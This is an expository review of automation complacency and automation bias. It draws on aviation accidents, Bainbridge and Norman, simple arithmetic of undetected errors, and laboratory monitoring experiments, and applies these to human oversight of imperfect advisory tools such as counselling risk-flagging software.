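# Automation complacency and human oversight of imperfect AI advisory tools

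## What automation complacency is, and why partial automation is thought dangerous

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, so that the person in charge misses its failures or notices them late. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft crews. It is now also a concern for drivers, plant operators and clinicians whose software produces recommendations, drafts or scores. The concern is greatest where a machine does most of a task and a person has to catch its errors.

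An accident in February 1985 shows why partial automation is thought dangerous. About 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power, which would normally have swung the nose to the right. The autopilot corrected for the swing until it reached its limit. By then, according to Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it, badly damaged. This type of autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, so the crew could have seen the growing correction in the position of the control wheel, but nothing drew their attention to it.

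### The terms

Whether that crew was complacent depends on the definition. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a working definition with three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimum, and the system's performance observably suffers. Watching a very reliable machine every second wastes effort, so it is sensible to look less often. Infrequent checking is complacent only if the person looks less often than they should, given how often the machine fails and how much harm a missed failure does. Norman's account of the 747 doesn't establish how often the crew should have looked at the control wheel, so the case fits the first and third parts of the definition, but we can't tell whether it fits the second.

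Critics of the term have long complained about that gap. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports their view that the term has no precise definition and gives only an illusion of understanding what causes risk. The three-part definition partly answers them, because an experimenter can count how often people check and compare the count with a standard, but that count is usually unavailable after an accident.

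Automation bias, a related fault, is giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence justifies. Unlike complacency, which is a failure to check, it can affect someone who has checked the evidence and still defers to the machine. Suppose a counselling service uses software that flags incoming messages for suicide risk. If a client describes a plan in unusual words, the software raises no flag, and the counsellor leaves the message in the queue, the counsellor has made an omission error, a failure to act because the tool gave no warning. If the software flags a quoted song lyric and the counsellor sends an ambulance, even though the rest of the conversation suggested no risk, the counsellor has made a commission error by acting on the tool's wrong advice. Either mistake could come from not reading the conversation or from reading it and discounting it, and an investigator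 cannot tell which from the outcome alone. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

The software in this example is an advisory tool, which recommends, drafts, scores or warns while a person decides. The 747's autopilot was partial automation, in which the machine does most of the task and a person must watch it and step in when it fails. The difference affects how well evidence about one applies to the other. When a machine acts by itself, its mistakes stand unless the supervisor intervenes, and the difficulty is staying alert through hours in which nothing happens. With an advisory tool, each recommendation normally reaches a person who must decide what to do with it, so the difficulty is continuing to examine recommendations that have nearly always been sound. A tool that stays silent until it detects danger falls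 between the two, because a clinician who waits for its warnings is in much the same position as a pilot watching an autopilot. Most of the classic arguments concern machines that act, so applying them to advisory tools is an inference that needs separate evidence.

### From incident reports to Bainbridge's ironies

The early cases came from aviation. On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines TriStar crashed into the Florida Everglades while its whole crew worked on a blown bulb in the landing-gear display. An alarm had sounded, but according to Harris (2014), in *Improving aircraft safety*, nobody noticed that the autopilot had disconnected and the aircraft was gently descending.

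Incidents that stopped short of a crash were another source. The US aviation regulator asked NASA, a third party with no power to regulate or punish, to collect reports of them and remove anything that identified the people involved. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an account of the scheme, dates the start of this Aviation Safety Reporting System to 15 April 1976. Analysts used complacency as one of the categories for sorting such reports, and the term soon drew criticism. Earl Wiener, a researcher at the University of Miami, asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether it was useful for air safety. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, cites that paper for a description in which experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. An investigator using so broad a description could apply the word to almost any competent crew that had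 made a mistake.

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, had by then rejected the assumption that automating a task removes human error from it. They suspected that flight-deck automation might already have gone past the best level. Their concerns included mistyped data, false alarms, the loss of pilots' skills and declining attention over a long watch. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes how managers, designers and regulators, by contrast, responded to operators' errors in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant by calling for systems without operators.

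In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why removing the operator does not work. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators in a control room run a continuous physical or chemical process. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected, and most of the later debate draws on two of the ironies she described.

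One reason partial automation is thought dangerous is the set of tasks it leaves to people. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include the hardest work in the plant: noticing that something abnormal has happened, diagnosing it and bringing the process back under control.

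Partial automation also gives operators less practice in the skills they need to take over, and the resulting loss of skill is now called deskilling. Bainbridge gave the example of moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when the process is already going wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve well only what they use often. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also passed on a concern that the first generation of automated plants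 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for people to monitor automation effectively. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose equipment has run well for a long time will not monitor it effectively. A deeper problem is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of them to reject.

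She recommended alarms backed by further alarms, equipment that fails obviously, a short period of manual control in every shift, and simulators where manual control is impossible. She warned against introducing artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. She thought the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

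### Norman and the half-capable machine

Don Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, came closer than Bainbridge to saying that one stage of automation is worse than the others. Critics blamed accidents on "overautomation", and Norman replied that the machines were not powerful enough. In *Problem of Automation* (Norman, 1990), the published version of his 1989 report, he attributed the trouble to machines with an "intermediate level of intelligence". Such machines can take over work that people used to do, but they cannot handle every abnormality or supply the running commentary that a human colleague gives without being asked. He concluded that designers should make them either less intelligent or more so.

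Norman asked his readers to imagine a captain who hands control to an autopilot, and then one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying any longer, but a first officer who had to keep correcting for a failing engine would probably say so. Norman's argument depends on that commentary, which the autopilot doesn't provide.

Norman found support in a fuel leak that a captain reported in 1987. The autopilot had quietly held the aircraft level while one wing grew lighter. The second officer remarked that a fuel tank that should have been idle was losing fuel. The captain then looked around the cockpit and first noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When Norman joined an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer again overlooked the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident.

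Norman's most telling case involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed at Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach; he may already have died. The first officer got no reply to his callouts but was not alarmed, because this captain rarely answered. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Evidently, a supervisor can miss a problem when the person or machine flying the aircraft is silent. A talking machine would not necessarily solve this, and Norman did not claim to know how to build one. A programmer could easily write a warning for one known fault, but nobody knew how to make a machine comment usefully on faults in general, and the alarms of the day irritated crews as much as they informed them.

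In *The Human Side of Automation*, a keynote to a conference on automated vehicles, Norman (2014) called the transition period between partly and fully automated driving the most difficult. He summarised his own earlier paper as an argument that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because supervisors would learn complacency. This was a change of emphasis, since in the earlier paper he had blamed missing feedback. Designers can repair poor feedback, but if people stop looking because a machine has a good record, each improvement in reliability makes them worse supervisors.

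A driver also has only a second or two to understand a fault, while a pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) estimated that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening. In ten seconds, a car at 60 miles an hour covers about 900 feet. Experientia's *Don Norman on why “mostly autonomous” cars are dangerous* quotes him dividing the progression from manual to autonomous driving into stages and fearing the one just short of full automation. Planners of AI for psychotherapy have since drawn up similar stages.

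His remedy in the keynote was "collaboration, not supervision". The driver would keep making the larger choices, such as where to turn and how fast to travel, while the machine did the exact steering and braking. The car would signal when it was nearing the limits of its ability without demanding constant attention, much as some cars already shake the steering wheel when they drift out of lane. The driver would then be involved throughout and would not need to be summoned in an emergency.

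All of these arguments rest on cases and on general findings about attention. Cases chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often silent correction does no harm, and they can also be described inaccurately. The 2016 article by Norman, Steve Casner and Ed Hutchins originally described the 1988 crash of an Airbus at an air show as a fight for control between crew and automation. After a former member of the US accident investigation board objected, they conceded that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. They held that their conclusions were unaffected, which is fair, but it also means that the example never supported those conclusions.

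### Three versions of the transition claim

The transition claim is that automation is most dangerous when it is good enough to earn trust but still needs supervision. "Most dangerous" can mean several things, and a little arithmetic separates them. Let reliability be the share of cases that a system handles correctly, so that its error rate is the remainder. Let the miss rate be the share of the system's errors that the supervising person fails to catch. The errors that reach the world are then

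undetected errors = number of cases × error rate × miss rate.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper about the people who supervise test cars, similarly bases its argument on multiplying how often the machine fails by how often the supervisor fails to deal with those failures.

(a) **People miss a larger share of failures as a system becomes more reliable.** Bainbridge and Norman both assert this, and an experimenter can test it by varying how often a system fails and counting how many of the failures people catch. A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more total harm, because a more reliable system also has fewer failures to miss.

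(b) **Over some range, a better system lets more errors through in total.** This happens only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate halves, for example, the miss rate has to more than double. Showing that people become less attentive is therefore not enough to establish this claim without also showing that the miss rate rises by that much.

(c) **The partly automated stage is worse than no automation.** Testing this claim requires a comparison with people doing the whole task unaided, who also make errors. Undetected errors could rise from one version of a system to the next yet stay well below the manual level, or fall with every improvement after starting above it. The comparison should also count what the formula leaves out, such as deskilling and the severity of the remaining errors.

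Norman's texts do not show him holding the strongest of these views, that partial automation is worse than none, though readers often attribute it to him. In 1989 he noted that accident rates had fallen as aircraft became more automated. In the 2014 keynote he expected automation to reduce road accidents and injuries, but warned that the remaining crashes would tend to be large. In *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers* (2015), he said he feared the rush towards full automation, but feared drivers distracted by their devices even more.

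Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse when they had a computer to aid them. The cause was extra work rather than complacency, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

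## When a better tool can lead to more harm

People who must both make their own decisions and check a computer, like the operators in Ephrath's study, can most easily reduce their workload by checking less. Whether a better tool then lets more errors through depends on how much they reduce their checking compared with how much the tool has improved.

### Why checking declines

Checking a recommendation properly means doing part of the task again. A counsellor who wants to know whether the software was right to leave a message unflagged has to read the conversation and judge the risk, which takes time away from other work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the review that gave the working definition of complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. They found it in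 both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

Manual tasks are more likely to get people's attention than checking the tool's output, because neglecting them has visible results. An unanswered message stays in the queue and the client complains, but a risk score looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it.

Each correct output also lowers what a person can expect to gain from the next check. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always finds an error if there is one. With a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer spends an average of half an hour for each error found. At 4% it takes an hour and a quarter, and at 0.5% it takes ten hours, twenty times as long as at 10%, even though a missed error may do just as much damage.

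A missed error should correct the habit of trusting the tool too much, but only if someone learns of it. If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors, then in 1,000 cases the tool makes 40 errors and the reviewer knows of 12. From experience, the reviewer would estimate an error rate of 1.2%, because the other 28 errors looked like successes. The less reviewers check, the more reliable the tool appears, and the less reason they see to check. A failing autopilot eventually breaks this loop because the aircraft does something nobody can ignore. But a counsellor who accepts a risk score that is too low may never find out, because the client may go elsewhere, or get worse months later without anyone connecting this to the score.

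How strongly this happens varies with the person and the setting. Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of an interaction between personal, situational and automation-related characteristics, in which attention plays a central role. In the counselling service, these characteristics might be the counsellor's trust in the software, the length of the queue and the software's record of errors. The interaction changes over time, so a counsellor who was careful with a new tool in a quiet week may be careless in a busy week six months later. They offer the model as a heuristic framework for research and design, and it does not predict what share of errors a particular counsellor will miss.

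*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* attempts a more exact theory using a connectionist model, a computer simulation in which a network of simple units learns by adjusting the connections between them. The model reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of varying the automation's reliability. Since such a simple learner shows this pattern, people may show it for reasons other than laziness or a poor attitude.

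### The arithmetic of undetected errors

With N for the number of cases, e for the error rate and m for the miss rate, the formula for undetected errors becomes

U = N × e × m.

If a new tool replaces an old one and the number of cases stays the same, U rises only when

m(new) ÷ m(old) > e(old) ÷ e(new).

The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases. All its numbers are invented.

| Tool | Error rate | Errors the tool makes | Miss rate | Undetected errors |
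|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Good | 4% | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| Excellent | 0.5% | 5 | 95% | about 5 |

From the weak tool to the good one, the error rate falls by a factor of 2.5 but the miss rate grows by a factor of 3.5, so more errors get through. From the good tool to the excellent one, the error rate falls eightfold and the miss rate cannot double because it is already 70%, so fewer errors get through. If people working without a tool would make 25 errors in the same 1,000 cases, only the good tool is worse than no tool. All three versions of the transition claim hold in this example: people miss a growing share of the tool's errors, the number of errors that get through rises over part of the range, and the middle stage is worse than unaided work.

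The peak depends heavily on the share of the good tool's errors that people miss. If they miss 45% instead of 70%, 18 errors get through and the peak disappears, even though 45% is still more than double their miss rate with the weak tool. The good tool does worse than the weak one only if the miss rate exceeds 50%, and worse than unaided work only if it exceeds 62.5%. Anyone who says that a particular tool is in the dangerous middle stage therefore needs a fairly exact miss rate.

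A larger caseload can bring the peak back. If the good tool saves staff time, a service may give them more clients, as could happen in therapy. With 1,500 cases and a miss rate of 45%, 27 errors get through, which is more than get through in 1,000 cases with the weak tool or with unaided staff. Each client's chance of an undetected error is still lower than under unaided care, at 1.8% instead of 2.5%. Whether the service does more harm overall depends on what would have happened to the 500 extra clients, who might have had no help or might have gone to a more careful service.

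Undetected errors cannot outnumber the errors the tool makes, so in 1,000 cases at most five errors from the excellent tool can go undetected, even if nobody checks its output. Any tool with an error rate below 2.5% leaves fewer errors than the unaided staff in this example, whether or not anyone checks it. A large enough improvement in the tool therefore outweighs any loss of attention. If people miss 20% of errors now, their miss rate can grow at most fivefold, so a new tool that cuts the error rate by more than a factor of five must reduce the total number of undetected errors.

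The ceiling limits the number of errors, not the damage they do. If each of the excellent tool's remaining errors were six times as serious as one of the good tool's, the two would do about equal harm. The formula also omits errors that the reviewer adds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. If the weak tool's attentive reviewer wrongly changes 1% of its 900 correct outputs, while the good tool's inattentive reviewer wrongly changes 0.2% of 960, the first total rises by nine errors to 29 and the second by about two to 30, leaving almost no difference between the tools.

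### Missing more without checking less

The miss rate can rise without people becoming careless. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Even a reviewer who reads everything will miss an error that the case notes give no way to spot.

Improving a tool can change its mix of errors. Suppose that 80 of the weak tool's 100 errors are obvious, such as a summary with the wrong client's name, and 20 are subtle, such as a summary that leaves out one ambivalent remark about wanting to live. The reviewer misses 5% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, or 20 in total. The developer then removes 60 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The reviewer is as vigilant as before but now misses 17 of the 40 remaining errors, so the miss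 rate rises from 20% to about 43%.

The total has still fallen, from 20 to 17. If people remain equally good at catching each kind of error, removing errors can only reduce the number that get through. The total can rise on the same caseload only if people get worse at catching at least one kind of error, or if the new tool makes hard-to-spot errors that the old one did not. The second can happen with tools that draft text, since a tool that used to produce garbled notes may start to produce fluent ones with an invented detail. An experimenter who wants to attribute a higher miss rate to complacency should therefore give people the same errors at every level of reliability.

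### When checking less is the right choice

Some researchers deny that infrequent checking is a failing. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when poor system design may be the cause. They also argued that checking infrequently may be the best use of a person's attention. For example, a nurse who glances at a monitor once a minute will miss about half of the faults that show for only thirty seconds. If her other patients need the rest of that minute more, checking once a minute is correct even though she misses those faults.

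It can also be reasonable to give weight to the absence of a flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages come from people in danger, and the software flags 19 of them along with 98 harmless messages. Only one of the 883 unflagged messages comes from someone in danger, compared with one in 50 of all the messages, so a counsellor who reads the unflagged ones more quickly is responding sensibly. The counsellor may still overlook that one message, and an investigator will probably attribute the error to over-reliance. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why Are People’s Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that the term "over-reliance" itself suggests a misunderstanding of why such errors happen. They describe diverse mechanisms behind errors with computer support, and warn that training or new procedures will fail if they address only some of them.

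Economists would treat checking as effort that a person supplies when it is worth the cost. A small model of this kind, again with invented numbers, shows that a perfectly sensible reviewer can produce a peak in undetected errors. Count each undetected error as one unit of harm and measure the reviewer's effort in the same units. Let q be the share of errors the reviewer catches, and suppose that catching more becomes steadily harder, so that effort costs q² ÷ 20 per case. The reviewer chooses q to minimise harm plus effort:

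e × (1 − q) + q² ÷ 20.

The reviewer's best choice is to catch a share q = 10e of the errors, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the tool's error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer catches every error. At 5%, the best choice is to catch half, so 25 errors get through in 1,000 cases. At 2%, 16 get through, and at 1%, 9 do. The most errors get through in the middle of the range, which is consistent with the transition claim.

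Yet each improvement in the tool lowers the combined total of harm and effort, from 50 units at an error rate of 10% to 37.5 at 5% and 18 at 2%. This holds for other numbers too, because a reviewer with a better tool could keep catching the same share of errors and have a lower total, and would choose a different share only if the total were at least as low. More undetected errors can therefore be part of a better overall result, provided that the reviewer counts all the harm and knows the true error rate.

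Neither condition is safe to assume in practice. The reviewer bears the effort of checking, while the client bears most of the harm from missed errors. If the reviewer gives that harm only half its true weight, the reviewer's best choice becomes q = 5e. A tool with a 20% error rate then gets a full check, and effort and harm total 50 units. A tool with a 10% error rate gets half as much checking, which lets 50 errors through and raises the total to 62.5. An employer who had to choose between these two tools and could not change the reviewer's priorities should keep the worse one, though a tool with a 5% error rate would be better than both, with a total of about 41 units.

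Misjudging the error rate does damage even when the reviewer cares about all the harm. At a true rate of 4%, such a reviewer should catch 40% of the errors. A reviewer who believes the rate is 1.2%, as in the earlier example, will aim to catch only 12%, so about 35 errors will get through instead of 24. This is complacency in the strict sense, because the reviewer checks less than the tool's reliability warrants.

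The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones drew much the same distinction in a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarises. She recommended that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived and tolerated it. This is useful in practice because better information about errors could help someone who underestimates a risk but would do little for someone who knowingly accepted it.

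Working out the right amount of checking is harder for a real task than in a toy model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts it for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks, and the way with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. The model therefore gives no support to the view that more reliable automation should be checked less often. In the reviewer's calculation above, the best level of checking does change with the error rate, so the answer depends on which penalties a modeller includes. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the model's optimum. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency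 should have made them less so, which counts against complacency as the explanation of those data.

### The charge that complacency is a folk model

A more radical objection is that complacency explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that someone could measure. An investigator might say that a crew missed a descent because it was complacent, then cite the missed descent as the evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel also object that no observation could prove such an explanation wrong.

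They also hold that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. British railway accident records suggest this happens. According to Aerossurance, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, more often than any other factor. In one near miss near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back along an open line without trouble in the morning and assumed they could do so again after lunch. Nobody in that team was supervising an automated system. Aerossurance wonders whether investigators were using "complacency" as a convenient label.

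Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to that proposal and to an earlier paper by Dekker and Woods. They complained that critics had caricatured their framework for designing automated systems as "abracadabra". They mainly argued that situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation rest on a large body of experiments. They said researchers can measure these states through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, can distinguish them from performance, and can prove claims about them wrong.

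This defence supports the concept of complacency only indirectly. Trust may be one cause of complacency, but measuring how much someone trusts a machine does not show that they checked it too little. To show that, a researcher needs a standard to compare their checking with. The sampling model supplies one, and the claim of complacency did badly when tested against it, so evidence can count against such a claim. The charge of circularity therefore fails against experiments that set a standard in advance. It remains a good objection to accident reports that infer complacency from the accident, and to experiments that infer it from missed failures alone.

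Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extended the criticism to the whole field, which in their view treats people as components of work systems. They trace this mechanical analogy back at least to Newton and to the French philosopher La Mettrie in 1747. The formula for undetected errors can encourage the same mistake, because it includes a miss rate for the reviewer, much like an engineer's failure rate for a valve. The multiplication is still correct, but the miss rate depends on the reviewer, the tool and the workload together, so a manager who measured it with the old tool cannot assume it will hold for the new one.

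## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automated systems

Experimenters plant the machine's failures themselves, so they can measure what share of them people miss. Managers can rarely do this for staff at work, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Experimenters also control how often the machine fails and what else people have to do at the same time.

An early experiment found little sign of complacency. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people perform a simulated air traffic control task, some with an aid that advised them of possible collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. If a good record makes people careless, those using the aid should have handled the late failure badly. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that they were slow to respond to the first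 failure but faster with the second.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a busier task. They suspected that the earlier session had been too short and had given participants too little else to do, since incident reports usually described complacency in pilots doing several jobs at once. Only the second suspicion was well supported, because the effect appeared after about 20 minutes in their own experiment.

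### The 1993 experiment

Forty people took part in two experiments, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they tracked a moving target by hand, switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks balanced, and watched dials showing the temperature and pressure of two engines. Software did most of the dial monitoring but missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

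Reliability here meant the percentage of engine malfunctions that the software handled. Prinzel gives the two levels as 87.5% and 56.25%, or 14 and 9 of every 16 malfunctions. The software stayed at one level throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

People whose software had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose software varied in reliability caught 82%. Average reliability cannot explain this difference, because the varying software averaged about 72%, which is between the two constant levels. Prinzel also reports no significant difference in detection between the groups with constant high and constant low reliability. When engine monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures at every level of reliability.

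Prinzel explains the effect of constancy with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an impression of a device when they first use it, and similar experiences later confirm that impression without further thought. Software that changes every ten minutes keeps disrupting the impression. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only whether variation helped. Participants may instead have noticed that the software did badly for ten minutes and started checking it more often.

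In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the experiment with the engine dials at the centre of the screen, to test whether people had missed failures because the dials were out of the way. Participants still missed many failures when the software's reliability stayed at 87.5%, and they again did better when it varied.

### Where the attention went

Detection fell when people had other work to do, and they were doing that work, so laziness is a poor explanation of these results. The people who only had to watch the engines caught almost everything, even though they had the dullest job and the most opportunity to be lazy. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy progress report, describes a related study of 24 people who were not pilots. Their performance on the other two tasks rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation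 when software took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes.

Overload doesn't explain the results either. In Morrison's report, detection was over 75% when people did all three tasks by hand, which was more work than doing two and backing up the software on the third. There was also no difference in performance on the manual tasks between people with constant and varying software. The constant groups could apparently have caught many more failures without doing measurably worse on their other work. This gives a standard for how much checking was possible, which accident reports lack, and by that standard the constant groups checked too little.

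Eye tracking measures monitoring more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots had to reach and report on assigned targets, look out for other camouflaged ones, and watch gauges for system failures. Some had no help with the gauges, and others had an aid that sounded an alarm. In quiet periods, pilots without an aid spent 13% of their looking time on the gauges. With an aid that never failed, this fell to 5.7%, and time on the camera view, where the camouflaged targets appeared, rose from 50% to about 59%.

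Those pilots were right to look away, since their aid was perfect and the experimenters had told them so. Pilots whose aid often missed failures looked at the gauges more, spending 18.6% of their looking time on them. People therefore adjust their checking to the machine, at least when someone has told them what kind of mistakes to expect.

In the Navy programme, people also supervised automated fuel management less well than automated engine monitoring. A dial outside its normal range always means the same thing, but whether a running pump is a good or bad sign depends on the state of the tanks and the other pumps. Someone who has not followed the recent history cannot judge it at a glance. A counsellor checking a risk score against a long conversation faces a similar difficulty.

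Experience reduces automation complacency but does not eliminate it. Morrison's report compares eight pilots with twelve non-pilots. The pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when monitoring by hand and about 55% of those the software failed to detect. The non-pilots' rate fell much further, from over 75% to about 32%, though eight pilots are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

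### Does a more reliable system make people miss more?

The 1993 experiment is the usual evidence for complacency, but its two constant-reliability groups did about equally badly, so it does not show that people miss a larger share of failures as reliability rises. In a separate study the same year, May, Molloy and Parasuraman found, as expected, that people caught a larger share of failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the least reliable automation, they caught a smaller share than people doing the task by hand.

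In a larger and later experiment, reported in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), reliability had almost no effect on the share of failures people caught. The 96 participants watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among them. They may never have worked out which display was least reliable, in which case the result describes people who do not know a system's reliability. Workload had a clearer effect, and people caught fewer failures when they were busy. They also overlooked the automation's silent misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

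People's beliefs about a system may affect their monitoring more than its actual record does. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people do a manual flying task while monitoring several aircraft displays, and those who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively. This was a correlation, so trust may not have been the cause. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people the circumstances in which the automation was more likely to fail, and detection improved. In Prinzel's experiment, people who were confident of their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but this confidence also limited how they used automation to manage their workload.

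### The 1993 figures in the formula

The table applies the formula for undetected errors to 100 engine malfunctions to show what these miss rates would mean in practice. It uses the overall detection rate of 33% for both constant groups, since they did not differ significantly, and 75% for people doing all three tasks by hand.

| Arrangement | Malfunctions left for the person to catch | Share the person misses | Undetected malfunctions |
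|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | about 44 | 67% | about 29 |
| Varying, about 72% reliable on average | about 28 | 18% | about 5 |
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 12.5 | 67% | about 8 |

Of the two constant-reliability systems, the more reliable one is far safer, and no plausible change in attention could have reversed this. At 87.5% reliability, at most 12.5 malfunctions in 100 can get through, even if the person catches none. At 56.25%, more than 12.5 get through once people miss over 29% of the malfunctions the software doesn't catch. Even if people had missed 30% of these with the less reliable system and all of them with the more reliable one, slightly fewer malfunctions would have gotten through with the more reliable system.

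Switching from the varying software to the constant software at 87.5% reliability, by contrast, cuts the software's errors by more than half but raises the miss rate from 18% to 67%, so undetected malfunctions increase from about 5 to about 8. This is the clearest laboratory example of more errors going undetected with a more reliable system, although the cause was the software's constant reliability, not its higher average reliability. The figure of 5 is uncertain because most of the varying software's errors came in its bad periods, and the 82% detection rate may not apply equally to good and bad periods.

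Compared with no automation, the constant system at 87.5% reliability cuts undetected malfunctions to about a third. The system at 56.25% is slightly worse than none, with 29 undetected malfunctions in 100 against 25, but the gap is too small to rely on. If these figures show a dangerous stage, it is at the weak end, where the software leaves so much for people to catch that their inattention lets many malfunctions through. Automation compares better with manual monitoring among the pilots, who missed about 30% of malfunctions by hand and about 45% of those the software overlooked. Even at the lower reliability, only about 20 in 100 would have got past them.

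These totals count all malfunctions as equally serious and exclude false alarms. They also come from a simulation in which engines failed far more often than real engines do.

### Rare failures and the first failure

Even the better software in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight, so its users had regular reminders that it could fail. Many real systems go months without failing. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to these conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

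This happened both to people who had several tasks and to people with one simple monitoring task. A group with a single, more complex monitoring task did equally well early and late. Competing work is therefore not the only cause of missed failures. Monotonous monitoring also reduces attention, as the vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on had found, while a more demanding display may keep people engaged.

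Driving experiments have produced similar results. De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulated automated vehicle whose system failed to deal with an emergency, and half of them missed the failure. In a later simulator study by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University, 60 people with no manual task to distract them were told to leave the steering, brake and accelerator alone and watch for hazards that the automation could not detect. According to the trade publication Electronics360, their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over a 40-minute drive, and most failed to notice vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions or intruding into their lane.

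People often handle an automated system's first failure after a reliable period worse than later ones. Participants in Thackray and Touchstone's study, which is usually cited as finding no complacency, responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second. In an experiment with twenty failures, only the first catches a participant unprepared, so the average understates how badly people handle a failure they don't expect.

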